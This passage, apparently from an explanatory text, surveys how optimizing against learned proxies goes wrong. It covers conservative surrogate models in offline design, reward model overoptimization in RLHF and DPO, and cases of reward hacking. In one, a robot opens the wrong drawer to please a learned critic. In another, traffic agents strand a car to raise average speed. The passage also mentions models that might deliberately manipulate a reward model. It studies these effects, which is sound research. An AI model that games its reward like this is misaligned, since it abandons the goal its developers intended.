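D is the set of recorded designs and μ is the set of designs that gradient ascent found. The first term is an ordinary fit to the records. The bracket measures how much higher the model's predictions are for the found designs than for the recorded ones, and the weight α sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Without the last term, the penalty would also lower the predictions for recorded designs.

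After training, the optimizer starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps up the model's gradient. Training used the same number of steps, so the optimizer stays in the region where training has corrected the model.

The robot leg shows what α does. The penalty removes the model's preference for the upper part, because nothing in the records supports that preference. With 50 steps and η = 0.02, and recorded lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, training settles at M = k(a + b), where k = 1/(1 + 1.5α). Gradient ascent then lengthens both parts equally:

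| α | Final length of each part | Predicted quality | Real quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 3.25 | 3.74 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The plain model led to a real quality of −12 after the same 50 steps. Now every prediction is too low, which is the safer error, and every robot is better than the best on record. But a large α makes the predictions so conservative that the design barely changes. The method also cannot account for dangers that are missing from the records. If legs longer than 1 buckled, the method would still lengthen them.

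Choosing α is hard without new experiments, and the right value depends on the scale of the scores. Trabucco and colleagues therefore put all scores on a common scale, set an upper limit τ on the bracket, and adjusted α during training to enforce that limit. They used τ = 0.5 for all designs described by continuous numbers and τ = 2 for all discrete ones, such as DNA sequences.

They also prove that if α is large enough, the designs that gradient ascent finds are, on average, at least as good as predicted. The proof assumes, among other things, a limit on how fast real quality can change between similar designs. The result does not guarantee that the designs are good.

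### Results on seven tasks

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from a benchmark introduced in *Design-Bench* (2022). Each method proposed 128 designs per task. The table gives the median score of those designs for six of the tasks, on a scale where the worst known design scores 0 and the best scores 1:

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | COMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
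| Ant (body of a simulated robot) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| D'Kitty (body of another robot) | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Hopper (controller for a hopping robot) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Superconductor (material) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA that binds a protein) | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| UTR (DNA that helps cells make protein) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

On the seventh task, designing a fluorescent protein, the best of the 128 designs scored 0.864 with either method. Plain gradient ascent did very badly on the three robot tasks, where COMs helped most. Gradient ascent worked well on Superconductor and TF Bind 8, where the conservatism of COMs made the designs somewhat worse.

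Plain gradient ascent looks much safer when only the best of the 128 designs is counted. On Hopper, its best design scored 1.04 on average, although its median was 0.09. An engineer who can build and test all 128 designs would hardly notice the failure, but one who can build only one robot probably would. By the best-of-128 measure, COMs had an average normalized score of 0.985 over the seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. Gradient ascent scored 0.852 when the only change was to average the predictions of several surrogate models, which tend to make different errors.

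Later results are less favourable to COMs. *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 methods on four tasks, and COMs had an average rank of 13.25, slightly behind plain gradient ascent at 12.75. But ranks don't show the size of the differences. COMs scored 0.88 on Ant, compared with 0.29 for gradient ascent, while gradient ascent led by less than 0.05 on each of the two DNA tasks. On three RNA design tasks, however, COMs scored only 0.14 to 0.21, compared with about 0.5 for gradient ascent.

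Dao and colleagues also trained the methods on only the worst of the recorded designs, so the optimizer had to go further to find a good one. With the full records for TF Bind 8, gradient ascent scored 0.985 and COMs scored 0.940. With the worst half, gradient ascent fell to 0.58 while COMs stayed at 0.94. With the worst tenth, gradient ascent scored 0.56 and COMs scored 0.77. We would expect this if the danger grows with distance from the data. Ant does not show the same trend, because gradient ascent did poorly there even with the full records.

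### Limits of the Design-Bench benchmark

A benchmark for this problem has to score any design a method proposes, including designs that nobody has made. Design-Bench can score TF Bind 8 designs exactly, because a table lists the measured value for all 65,536 possible sequences. It scores robot bodies with a simulator, and designs for Superconductor, UTR and the fluorescent protein with another learned model. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) gives a rank correlation of 0.79 for the scoring model in ChEMBL, a task about drug-like molecules. The scoring model and the surrogate learn from overlapping data, so a method can do well by finding errors the two models share.

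Several researchers have stopped using some of the tasks. *ExPT* (2023) leaves out Superconductor because the scoring model's output correlates only weakly with the values in the dataset, Hopper because its scores are inconsistent with the recorded ones, and ChEMBL because all methods did about equally well on it. Dao and colleagues exclude the same three. COMs had their most striking result on Hopper, where their best design scored 1.3 times as high as that of any earlier method. Of the tasks in the table, only Ant, D'Kitty and TF Bind 8 have exact scores that these researchers trust. COMs had a better median than gradient ascent on the two robot tasks and a worse one on TF Bind 8, the DNA task.

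TF Bind 8 is also a mild test of extrapolation. Its records contain half of all possible eight-letter sequences, so even the best sequence is probably only a letter or two away from a recorded one.

Design-Bench also notes that simple methods did comparatively well, and that the field still needed a way to choose a method's settings using only the recorded data. Researchers can try many settings and see which scores highest on the benchmark. An engineer who has only the records can't do this, so published scores may be higher than the same methods would achieve in practice.

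### What other methods assume

All methods for this problem have to assume something about designs outside the records:

| Method | How it chooses a design | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMs | Climbs a model trained to underrate unfamiliar designs | Gradient ascent in training finds the same kinds of error as the final search |
| Inverse models | Learn to generate a design for a given score, then generate one for a very high score | The link between scores and designs continues above the highest recorded score |
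| Ranking | Learns which of two designs is better, then climbs that model | The order among recorded designs extends to better ones |
| Error bars | Prefer designs that are good even at the low end of the predicted range | The range is still valid for the designs that the search selects |

An inverse model learns what recorded designs look like, so its output is more likely to be a working design. On the seven tasks, the medians of one such method, model inversion networks, averaged 0.574, almost as high as the 0.590 of COMs. But Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* that asking an inverse model for a score higher than any in the records is still extrapolation.

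The case for training a model to rank designs is that choosing the best one doesn't require exact predictions. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, note that adding a constant to every prediction does not change which design comes out best. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, show mathematically that if the best designs beat the rest by at least γ, the chance that a model ranks a good design below a worse one is at most 8/γ² times its squared error, plus terms for limited data. With scores between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.05, the factor is 3,200, so even a small squared error can leave the bound too loose to guarantee anything. Training directly on comparisons avoids that factor.

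Lyu and colleagues compare upper limits on the error, so they do not prove that ranking is better in every case. Their ranking method had the best average rank among seven recent methods on five Design-Bench tasks, but some margins were small. On TF Bind 10, a longer version of the DNA task, it scored 0.686 against 0.675 for the runner-up, with standard deviations of about 0.05. Ranking also would not have helped the robot designer, because the model 3a − b puts all the recorded robots in the right order.

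An error margin that is right for most designs can be wrong for the chosen one. A common way to set the margin is to measure the model's errors on held-out designs and subtract enough from each prediction to cover, say, 80% of those errors. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, tested such margins on problems where they knew every answer. The margins were accurate for randomly chosen designs, but for the designs the model rated highest, they failed in up to 99% of searches, although the intended failure rate was 20%.

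Fannjiang and Listgarten discuss a correction that gives more weight to the held-out designs that most resemble the ones the search selects. It uses the same probability ratio, w(s), as the error bound for optimizers that move away from their data. Like that bound, it works only if the records include designs similar to the selected ones.

### When the records contain enough information

Qian and colleagues asked what a model has to get right for offline optimization to succeed. A standard criterion in learning theory, called "probably approximately correct", requires that a reasonable number of samples almost always yields a model that is accurate on most new cases of the same kind. They review proofs that meeting this criterion does not guarantee that offline optimization will succeed.

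One of the proofs concerns problems like placing mobile phone masts. Suppose a company can build k masts and wants to reach as many people as possible, and it has records of how many people various sets of masts would reach. It can learn to predict that number accurately for almost any set. If it could look up the true number for any set, it could also choose masts well with a simple "greedy" method that keeps adding the mast that reaches the most new people. But with only a realistic number of records, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible coverage, because the best set depends on details that the records almost never reveal.

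Qian and colleagues then prove that the model only needs to be accurate at the points the optimizer evaluates. With exact predictions, the greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 65% of the best coverage with 10 masts and 63% with 100. If each of those predictions is within 1% of the truth, their formula lowers the guaranteed minimums to 59% and 31%. The errors add up over the choices, so a long search needs a more accurate model than a short one.

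They prove a similar result for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by following its slope downhill. After T steps, the result is above the true minimum by at most:

(g + ζ)D/√T + ζD

Here g is the steepest slope of the true function, D is the width of the region searched, and ζ is the largest error in the model's slope at any point on the path. Taking more steps shrinks the first part but doesn't remove the second.

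An engineer cannot check this condition in advance, because the path leads to designs that have not been measured. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method, which learns from imitation search paths built from the records, was inspired by the theorem but is not covered by it. The method had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks.

Lyu and colleagues prove an upper limit on ranking errors that grows with the average distance between the near-best designs and the records. In a test on a two-variable function with three peaks, they trained three models on the worst 60% of the sampled points, and every model's ranking errors rose with distance from the training data. The theorem shows that the guarantee weakens with distance, which falls short of their conclusion that no offline method can avoid overrating designs when the best ones are far away.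 A method could still succeed if its assumption happened to be right, but the engineer could not tell from the records whether it was.

### When a model may replace an experiment

Many engineers can run some new experiments, and Ma and Zhao studied how to use them. They started from the common practice of trusting a surrogate model if it has a high R². Suppose the quality of 10,000 designs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model rates every design exactly right except the worst, which it rates highest. The model's R² is about 0.999, but an engineer who picks its top-rated design gets the worst one.

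This also happened with ordinary models. In one of their tasks, choosing the settings of a machine-learning program, two linear models trained by the same method each overrated about 25% of randomly chosen candidates. But when each was used to select the best of 1,000 candidates, one model's selection was never overrated and the other's always was.

Ma and Zhao prove that a model's choice is always within ε of the best available if and only if the model never reverses the order of two designs whose real quality differs by more than ε. Checking every pair would require measuring every design, which the model is meant to avoid. They recommend testing the model the way the engineer will use it, by drawing a set of candidates, letting the model choose one, measuring that one, and repeating. After about 300 rounds without a failure, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the model's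 choices fail less than 1% of the time. To give the same assurance for sets of 100 candidates, a test on randomly chosen designs would have to show that the model overrates no more than one design in 10,000.

One study compared R² with a test of the model's choices on 432 models. The hardest task was to choose among 15,625 neural network designs after training only on the worse half. In that task, R² had a rank correlation of 0.33 with how much quality the model's choices lost, while the test of its choices, run for 120 rounds, had a correlation of 0.80.

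The number of measurements a learned model saves depends on what the engineer needs. If the engineer must prove which item on a fixed list is best, and the items have no structure in common, the model saves none because every item must be measured. If any sufficiently good design will do, and the engineer can generate candidates easily, the model can save many. In Ma and Zhao's search for network designs in the top 1%, a tested model cut the number of measurements per design found by a factor of 25 compared with random search. For a project that needed 100 such designs, the factor was 14 after counting the measurements used to train and test the model. The advantage might be smaller compared with a better search method that doesn't use a model.

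These savings last only until the engineer retrains the model or changes where the candidates come from. The engineer then has to repeat the test with new measurements. The model's predictions cannot replace those measurements. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a search that counts predictions as measurements always certifies the wrong design without running any experiments.

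## Optimizing language models against learned reward models

Developers of language models have much the same problem as designers of proteins and robots. They want a language model to give answers that people would judge good, but training takes far more judgements than people can supply. They therefore optimize the language model against a reward model, which predicts those judgements.

The reward model learns from comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability:

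P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(M(B) − M(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 73%, and a two-point lead makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

Developers can then use the scores for best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model, or for reinforcement learning, which does. In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the policy) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely.

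### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens to the goal as this optimization gets stronger. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the goal. This gold model compared pairs of answers and always labelled the one it scored higher as better. The team used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its gold and proxy scores, setting the original policy's average to zero on both.

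As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100, it was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

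To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n. The gold score R then follows these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α controls how fast the gold score climbs and β how strongly the curve bends down. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

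The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly calls α/2β the maximum score.) The score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

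With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Going far past the peak with best-of-n sampling therefore takes an enormous number of answers per prompt, which gives some protection against overoptimization. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

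Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the gold scores well, which is much stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, however, a single value of α fitted every size and only β shrank, so larger reward models delayed the downturn without changing the initial rise.

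More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Training on 8,000 different comparisons greatly improved the gold score, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

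In this experiment, the commonly used penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Policies with the same KL divergence from the initial policy had the same gold score whether or not they were trained with the penalty, although those trained with it had higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

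KL divergence was also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and also to overoptimize. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

### Whether the downturn is extremal Goodhart

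Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it, so they link regressional Goodhart to α and extremal Goodhart to β.

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at some point extra length stops improving them. The training data contains no examples of this, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

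This explanation is now common, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives it too.

The explanation is plausible, but the curves alone do not establish it. They rule out bell-curve noise as the cause, but heavy-tailed noise could also make the gold score rise and then sink back toward its starting level. If that noise were unrelated to quality, it could not push the average below the starting level, because selecting for a high proxy score still favours better answers at any given level of noise. A gold score well below its starting level would therefore be stronger evidence of extremal Goodhart than a downturn, though still not proof. A direct test would check whether particular features, such as length, stop predicting the gold score outside the range covered by the comparisons.

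The gold model also limits what the experiment can show about people. For the riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was a rambling one about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge", which most people would consider the better answer. The gold and proxy models were both built on GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that cannot show up as a gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, as when a labeller prefers an answer that only looks right.

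Gao et al. did not expect their results in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The scaling laws they found might not hold for models that can.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. For each pair of answers, it raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's, relative to that ratio under the original policy. Because DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, one might hope that it would prevent overoptimization.

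Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization in DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They used these methods to train models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their measure of the goal was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the original. In runs that allowed large moves, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

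Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The results therefore support the rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support either formula.

DPO can fail in this way because the comparisons cover few of the possible answers. Training can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, as long as the worse one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has compared. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds that DPO's built-in restraint on the policy works only near the starting point. It cites experiments in which performance fell for methods that keep sampling new answers, and fell further for methods that train on a fixed set.

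### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on comparisons of the optimized policy's answers. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The sum over all k rounds is:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each round helps less than the one before.

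*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, using a gold model with 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point, although slight overoptimization remained. The gains shrank after three rounds, which is roughly consistent with the formula.

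In this experiment, Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its original state every round. The formula instead assumes that each round continues from the last policy. When they trained that way, the policy overoptimized in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

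*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating only a small part of the reward model at every training step, as an alternative to full retraining that takes less compute.

### More data and more accurate judges

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the highest gold score depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that it grows with √(log m), where m is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log m), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

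They derive the rule from a simple model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. A set of m comparisons covers at most 2m answers, and the expected maximum of 2m draws grows only with the square root of log m. In this model, the best achievable quality levels off once the optimizer has used all the information in the comparisons. The rule describes only the height of the peak, not how far the goal falls beyond it. For the smallest proxies, log m fitted about as well as its square root.

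A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy, though one would expect it to. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out error are equally robust to optimization, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a counterexample. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The models that reasoned first were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the models that answered immediately trained policies with a higher peak gold rating.

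Performance on the goal also fell in these experiments. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating dropped from 803 to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. On average, ratings ended 130 points below their peak with reasoning judges and 60 points below with the other judges. Part of each drop may be chance, because the highest of 47 noisy measurements will usually be above the last one even if the policy has not gotten worse.

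With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end, at about step 460. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters, but they measured KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps. The two results may be compatible, because a larger policy might move further in KL divergence with each step.

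The comparison between the two kinds of judge depends heavily on the gold model, which answers without reasoning, as the non-reasoning judges do, and so may share their preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a non-reasoning judge in only 42 pairs. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy at its peak began with the same line, so a policy can apparently get a high gold score despite a fault that most readers would notice.

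The pattern is not limited to learned scores, since *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with rewards based on rubrics.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Robots provide a test in which a simulator can measure the goal directly, without a gold model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, two models that score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. Before this training, the robot opened the right drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time. The rates then changed as follows, in percentage points:

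| Source of the reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Here the success rate rose, but less than with training on the true result, and for Robometer the 3.7-point gap could be due to chance. The clear harm was an increase in wrong drawers, which the success rate alone does not show. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised the share of wrong drawers from 8.3% to 24.2%, compared with 10.0% after training on the true result.

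Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, mainly because the robot achieved little in most failures and so got a low score. But Robometer gave using the wrong drawer almost the same score as using the right one. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring failures with a mixture of runs that used the right drawer and runs that used the wrong one.

We can follow this step by step with a known result. If training maximizes the average score minus b times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each outcome by exp(score/b), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller b means stronger optimization. Suppose that the right drawer scores 0.55, the wrong one 0.60 and other failures 0.10. Starting from the robot's real rates, we get:

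| b | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| 0.13 | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 91% | 0% |

Weak optimization makes both success and wrong drawers more frequent, as in the experiment, but strong optimization reduces success below its starting level. If the right drawer scored slightly higher instead, strong optimization would eventually eliminate the wrong ones.

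Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube and ignore a decoy. From the robot's behaviour before training, they predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would lead to more wrong stacks after training with Robometer. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it did not increase them.

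The drawer example also shows that a rise and fall in the goal, as in Gao's curves, is not enough to show extremal Goodhart. The robot's success rate rises and then falls below its starting level, although the robot never does anything new. It opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before training, and the reward model already overrated those attempts. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the bad outputs were already common and overrated before optimization began.

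## Whether learned proxies extrapolate worse than hand-written ones

The robot that opened the wrong drawers got its rewards from learned models. Training on the simulator's own record of success, a check that a programmer wrote, barely increased the share of wrong drawers. That record was the goal itself, so the experiment compared two learned proxies with the goal and doesn't show that hand-written proxies are safer to optimize.

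### The case for each kind

Training fits a learned proxy to the cases in its data. For inputs unlike those cases, its scores are a by-product of the training method and the random starting point. In the robot-leg example, countless formulas fitted the records equally well, and one of them led the search to a leg of negative length. A network that scores texts or images can receive far more inputs than it was trained on. Some unfamiliar inputs will probably get very high scores by accident, and an optimizer searches for high scores. Nobody can find these inputs just by reading the network's parameters.

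The author of a short formula can work out its output for any input and can add knowledge that is missing from the data. The robot designer could add a rule that scores any leg with a negative-length part as zero, even without having recorded such a leg. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, argues that a program that checks whether code passes its tests is not affected by flattery, unlike a learned scorer. But it calls such checks hard to game only "when the proxy equals the goal".

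The main argument for learned proxies is that people can rarely write down everything they want. A formula that judges essays by their spelling errors and paragraph lengths would misjudge ordinary essays as well as unusual ones. A network trained on readers' judgements can pick up qualities that nobody knows how to define, so it may start much closer to the goal. A formula can also be predictable and still be wrong. The farmer can easily calculate the straight line's prediction for 15 bags of fertilizer, but it is 21 tonnes too high.

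### How neural networks extrapolate

A network's scores far from its training data are partly predictable. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight-line pieces. The pieces can follow a curve closely where there are data, but the outermost ones continue in the same direction forever.

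Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of ReLU networks become almost linear just outside the training range. Along directions away from the origin, a linear fit to the predictions had an R² above 0.99. They proved that extremely wide two-layer networks behave this way, and observed the same behavior in networks of other widths and depths.

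We can apply this to the farmer. Suppose a network matches the harvest curve exactly within the tested range, then continues in a straight line from the edge:

| Bags | Real gain (tonnes) | Prediction after testing 0–1 bags | Prediction after testing 0–7 bags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 12.1 | −1.1 |

Both networks are badly wrong at 15 bags, but only the first would make an optimizer choose the wrong dose. Its prediction is still rising at the edge of its data, so it keeps rising without limit beyond that point. The second network's data extend past the peak, so its highest prediction is at the right dose, 5 bags. But a design with thousands of features can leave the range of the data in thousands of directions, and a rising prediction in just one of them can take the search outside that range.

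Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true relation is a straight line and the data cover every direction. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors on such relations when one feature never varied in the data, or when some features were always positive. The robot-leg records had a similar gap, because the two parts of the leg never differed in length.

Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic relations well, but four-layer ones did not. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model is reliable outside its data only if its structure matches the process that generated the data. A hand-written formula has to meet the same condition. The farmer's straight line does not meet it, but a quadratic formula would, whether the farmer wrote it or a computer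 found it.

Other experiments seem to contradict the straight-line result. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually moved toward a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a network that predicts a quantity, that guess is typically the average. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed terms had more influence on the output.

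Both results can be right because the two groups tested different kinds of departure from the training data. Xu and colleagues used increasingly large inputs, while Kang and colleagues mostly used inputs of ordinary size but unfamiliar content, such as blurred photographs and sketches.

A drift toward the average would help whoever is optimizing the proxy. If the farmer's network predicted the average gain from the first trials, 0.47 tonnes, for every unfamiliar dose, one bag would have the highest predicted gain. The farmer would miss the better harvest at 5 bags but would not ruin the crop. Kang and colleagues used the effect to make an image classifier cautious. The classifier predicted the reward for each possible answer, where naming the right class earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4 and declining to answer earned 0. With ten classes, a random guess earns −3.5 on average, so as the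 images got noisier and the predictions drifted toward these averages, the classifier declined more often.

This protection is weakest against an optimizer, because a search for the highest score will find the inputs that score high even if most unfamiliar inputs get average scores. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant than they did on ordinary images, and the signals inside the network grew stronger. Another network, trained to estimate people's ages, gave higher estimates as the researchers added speckled noise to the photographs, possibly because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

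### Learned rewards that failed to train a new agent

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested what happens when a new agent optimizes a reward learned while training an earlier one. They first trained an agent and a reward model together. A simulated judge compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, the reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the updated reward. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new agent from scratch, and measured that agent's performance by the true reward.

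One task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers trained the first agent for between 1 million and 8 million steps, keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the first agent but made the new agent worse. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, so the reward model was trained on little of the bad or mediocre behaviour that a new agent starts with. McKinney and colleagues suggest that it therefore guided new agents poorly early in their training. An agent can thus leave the observed range by performing worse than the examples, as well as by performing better.

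The reward model failed differently in a small gridworld, where the agent earned its reward by staying in one of two rooms. The first agent rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes scored places there higher than anywhere in the rewarded room. New agents trained on a single reward network were inconsistent, and many earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the scores of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent from the same run.

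Averaging helps because a high score has to appear in most of the networks to remain high in the average. Suppose the right room is worth 2 points, and a network gives each of 100 unvisited squares a random score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one square outscores the right room is 90% with one network, and about 1 in 2,600 with the average of five networks whose errors are independent.

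However, the networks' errors may not be independent. Five ReLU networks trained on the farmer's first plots would all predict a rising harvest, and so would their average. Rocha and colleagues report a case in which an ensemble of deep networks made wrong predictions with high confidence far from its training data.

The gridworld result may also not carry over to larger tasks, as McKinney and colleagues acknowledge. Training the first agent for longer made the failures worse in HalfCheetah, but did not clearly do so in the gridworlds. The HalfCheetah experiment also provides little evidence about hand-written proxies, because its true reward is a simple formula, and anyone able to write it down would have had no need to learn it.

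### Hand-written rewards and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied nine hand-designed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored higher on the proxy but lower on the goal. In four of those five, performance on the goal fell suddenly at some level of capability.

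One proxy for short journeys was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged a car onto a highway, slowing the other traffic slightly, while agents with large networks left it stopped on the ramp. If 19 cars travelling at 20 metres per second have to slow to 18 to let one car in, all 20 cars then travel at 18. If the car stops on the ramp instead, the person in it never arrives, but the other cars keep their speed and the average is 19.

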